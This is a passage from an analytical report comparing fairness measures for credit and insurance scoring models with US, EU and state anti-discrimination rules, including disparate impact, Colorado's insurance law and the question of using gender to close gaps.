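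Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims because the Fair Housing Act also applies to them, and *Inclusive Communities* allows such claims under that law. The federal housing department (HUD) has proposed to delete its own regulations on disparate impact and leave the interpretation of such claims to the courts. It had not finalised that proposal when it proposed further deletions in August (HUD, 2026).

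### State rules

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. By early September 2026, California's legislature had passed a bill to strengthen enforcement of fair-lending laws (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers employment, housing and home lending, including automated decisions.

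In September, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the New Jersey rule. Romero (2026) summarises the complaint in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association objects that the rule lets a challenger rely on national or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, and doesn't require the challenger to show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. If the association reads the rule correctly, a low index calculated from a lender's applicants would be a weak defence. No court had ruled on the complaint when Romero wrote.

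Colorado has come closest to requiring numerical tests of insurance models. A 2021 law forbids insurers to use external consumer data, such as credit scores or shopping habits, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, ethnic origin, sex or disability, among other attributes (JD Supra, 2023). Under the law, discrimination is unfair if the data are correlated with a protected attribute, their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group, and that outcome exceeds what the relation to insurance costs can reasonably explain.

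Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, life insurers would estimate applicants' race and ethnicity, then test approval decisions, premiums and individual variables. Errors in those estimates would carry over into the test results.

Colorado has not adopted the test. It has required life insurers to have a system for managing these risks since 2023, and extended the requirement to motor and health insurers in October 2025, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). But ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* (2026) reports that these insurers don't have to describe their quantitative tests in their annual reports until the state adopts testing rules. Insurers must therefore look for unfair discrimination without an official method or threshold.

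### Which index comes closest to each rule?

| Rule | Nearest index constraint | Number in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on different insurance prices for men and women | Total index of zero | None |
| EU ban on indirect discrimination | Limit on the first-order index | None |
| US credit rule since July 2026 | Total index of zero, except for age | None |
| US disparate impact in employment | Limit on the first-order index of the decision | Four-fifths, as a rule of thumb |
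| US disparate impact in housing and mortgages | Limit on the first-order index of the decision | None |
| Colorado insurance law | Limit on group differences that costs don't explain | None yet |

Legal bans on using a protected attribute match their index fairly well, since the blind score satisfies both the ban and a limit on the index. However, the index measures variance, which has no direction. An index for age is therefore the same whether a credit score favours older applicants or penalises them by the same amount, but the American credit rule allows the first and forbids the second. The rule also depends on the lender's intention. A lender that chooses an input in order to exclude women breaks the rule even if gender is not an input, but no index can distinguish this lender from one that chose the same input because it predicts repayment.

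For disparate impact and indirect discrimination, the index can at most help show that the groups fare differently, which is the first step of the test. The rest of the test depends on facts the index does not measure. For example, the bank's justification for the blind score is strong if repayment depends only on working pattern and much weaker if it depends only on gender, but the first-order index is the same in both cases.

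Because the law looks for alternatives, the legal limit depends on what other models the bank could use. Suppose the bank uses the earlier score X + G, where G records gaps in employment and gender has a first-order index of 40%. Replacing G with savings, which are unrelated to gender, narrows the gap between men and women and lowers the index to 18%. If the second score predicts repayment equally well, a challenger can argue that the bank should have used it. If savings are a poor predictor of repayment, the bank may be able to keep the first score. A fixed cap of 20% would rule out the first score and allow the second, regardless of how well either predicts repayment.

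No rule in the table resembles a limit on the Shapley effect. The credit rule allows the blind score and forbids the gap-removing score, but a Shapley limit can't separate them. If the bank has only gender and part-time work to go on, it can meet a Shapley limit between 10% and 18% only by putting gender into the formula, which would break the law, or by giving everyone the same score. A limit on the first-order index below 36% creates the same problem.

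### Can a lender use gender to remove a gap?

The gap-removing score ranks a woman above a man with the same working pattern. If the bank accepts her and rejects him, he can argue that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, which is the ordinary meaning of disparate treatment. The credit rule has no exception for good intentions, and its clause on proxies covers attempts to help a group as well as to harm one. An EU insurer that adjusted prices in this way would violate Article 5(1). A 1991 provision of US employment law forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs according to race or sex.

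Defenders of such corrections argue that a model that ignores protected attributes can still be unfair. The insurer that overcharged members of one race because they liked red cars could stop only by taking race into account. Disparate-impact law also requires companies to pay attention to group differences, so it would be strange if responding to them were illegal. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court wrote that housing authorities may use race-neutral tools to promote diversity, and that awareness of race does not by itself invalidate such efforts.

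HUD argues that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations towards "racial balancing", which the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar argument against New Jersey, and the CFPB worries that lenders will consider protected characteristics to avoid liability. The equal protection guarantee binds governments rather than private banks, so it would matter most if a regulator imposed an importance constraint. A cap for ethnicity would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than one for gender, because American courts apply their strictest test to racial classifications and a somewhat less strict one to classifications by sex.

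The case for using the attribute is stronger when the company needs it only to build the model. An insurer that sets discrimination-free prices, for example, needs data on gender to estimate claims but charges the same amount to men and women who are otherwise alike. This fits the Commission's distinction between calculations for a portfolio and prices for individuals.

American employment law makes a related distinction between designing a test and setting aside its results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the judgment allows an employer to consider, before anyone takes a test,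 how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Training a model under a constraint resembles designing a test, unlike adding points for women afterwards, which resembles changing the results.

Even a model that does not use gender may be open to challenge under the new credit rule. The bank could choose weights on permitted inputs so that their correlations with gender cancel out, but an opponent could call an input included only for that purpose a proxy designed to advantage women. Giving less weight to an existing proxy is easier to defend because it reduces the bank's reliance on a stand-in for gender. Choosing the less unequal of two equally accurate models is easier still, since the bank loses no accuracy in predicting repayment. The courts will have to decide how far the clause on proxies reaches.

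The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, which they were previously allowed to do. Regulation B still lets lenders use otherwise restricted information to test their own compliance, so a bank may be able to measure gender's share of its scores even though it is not allowed to use gender to change them.
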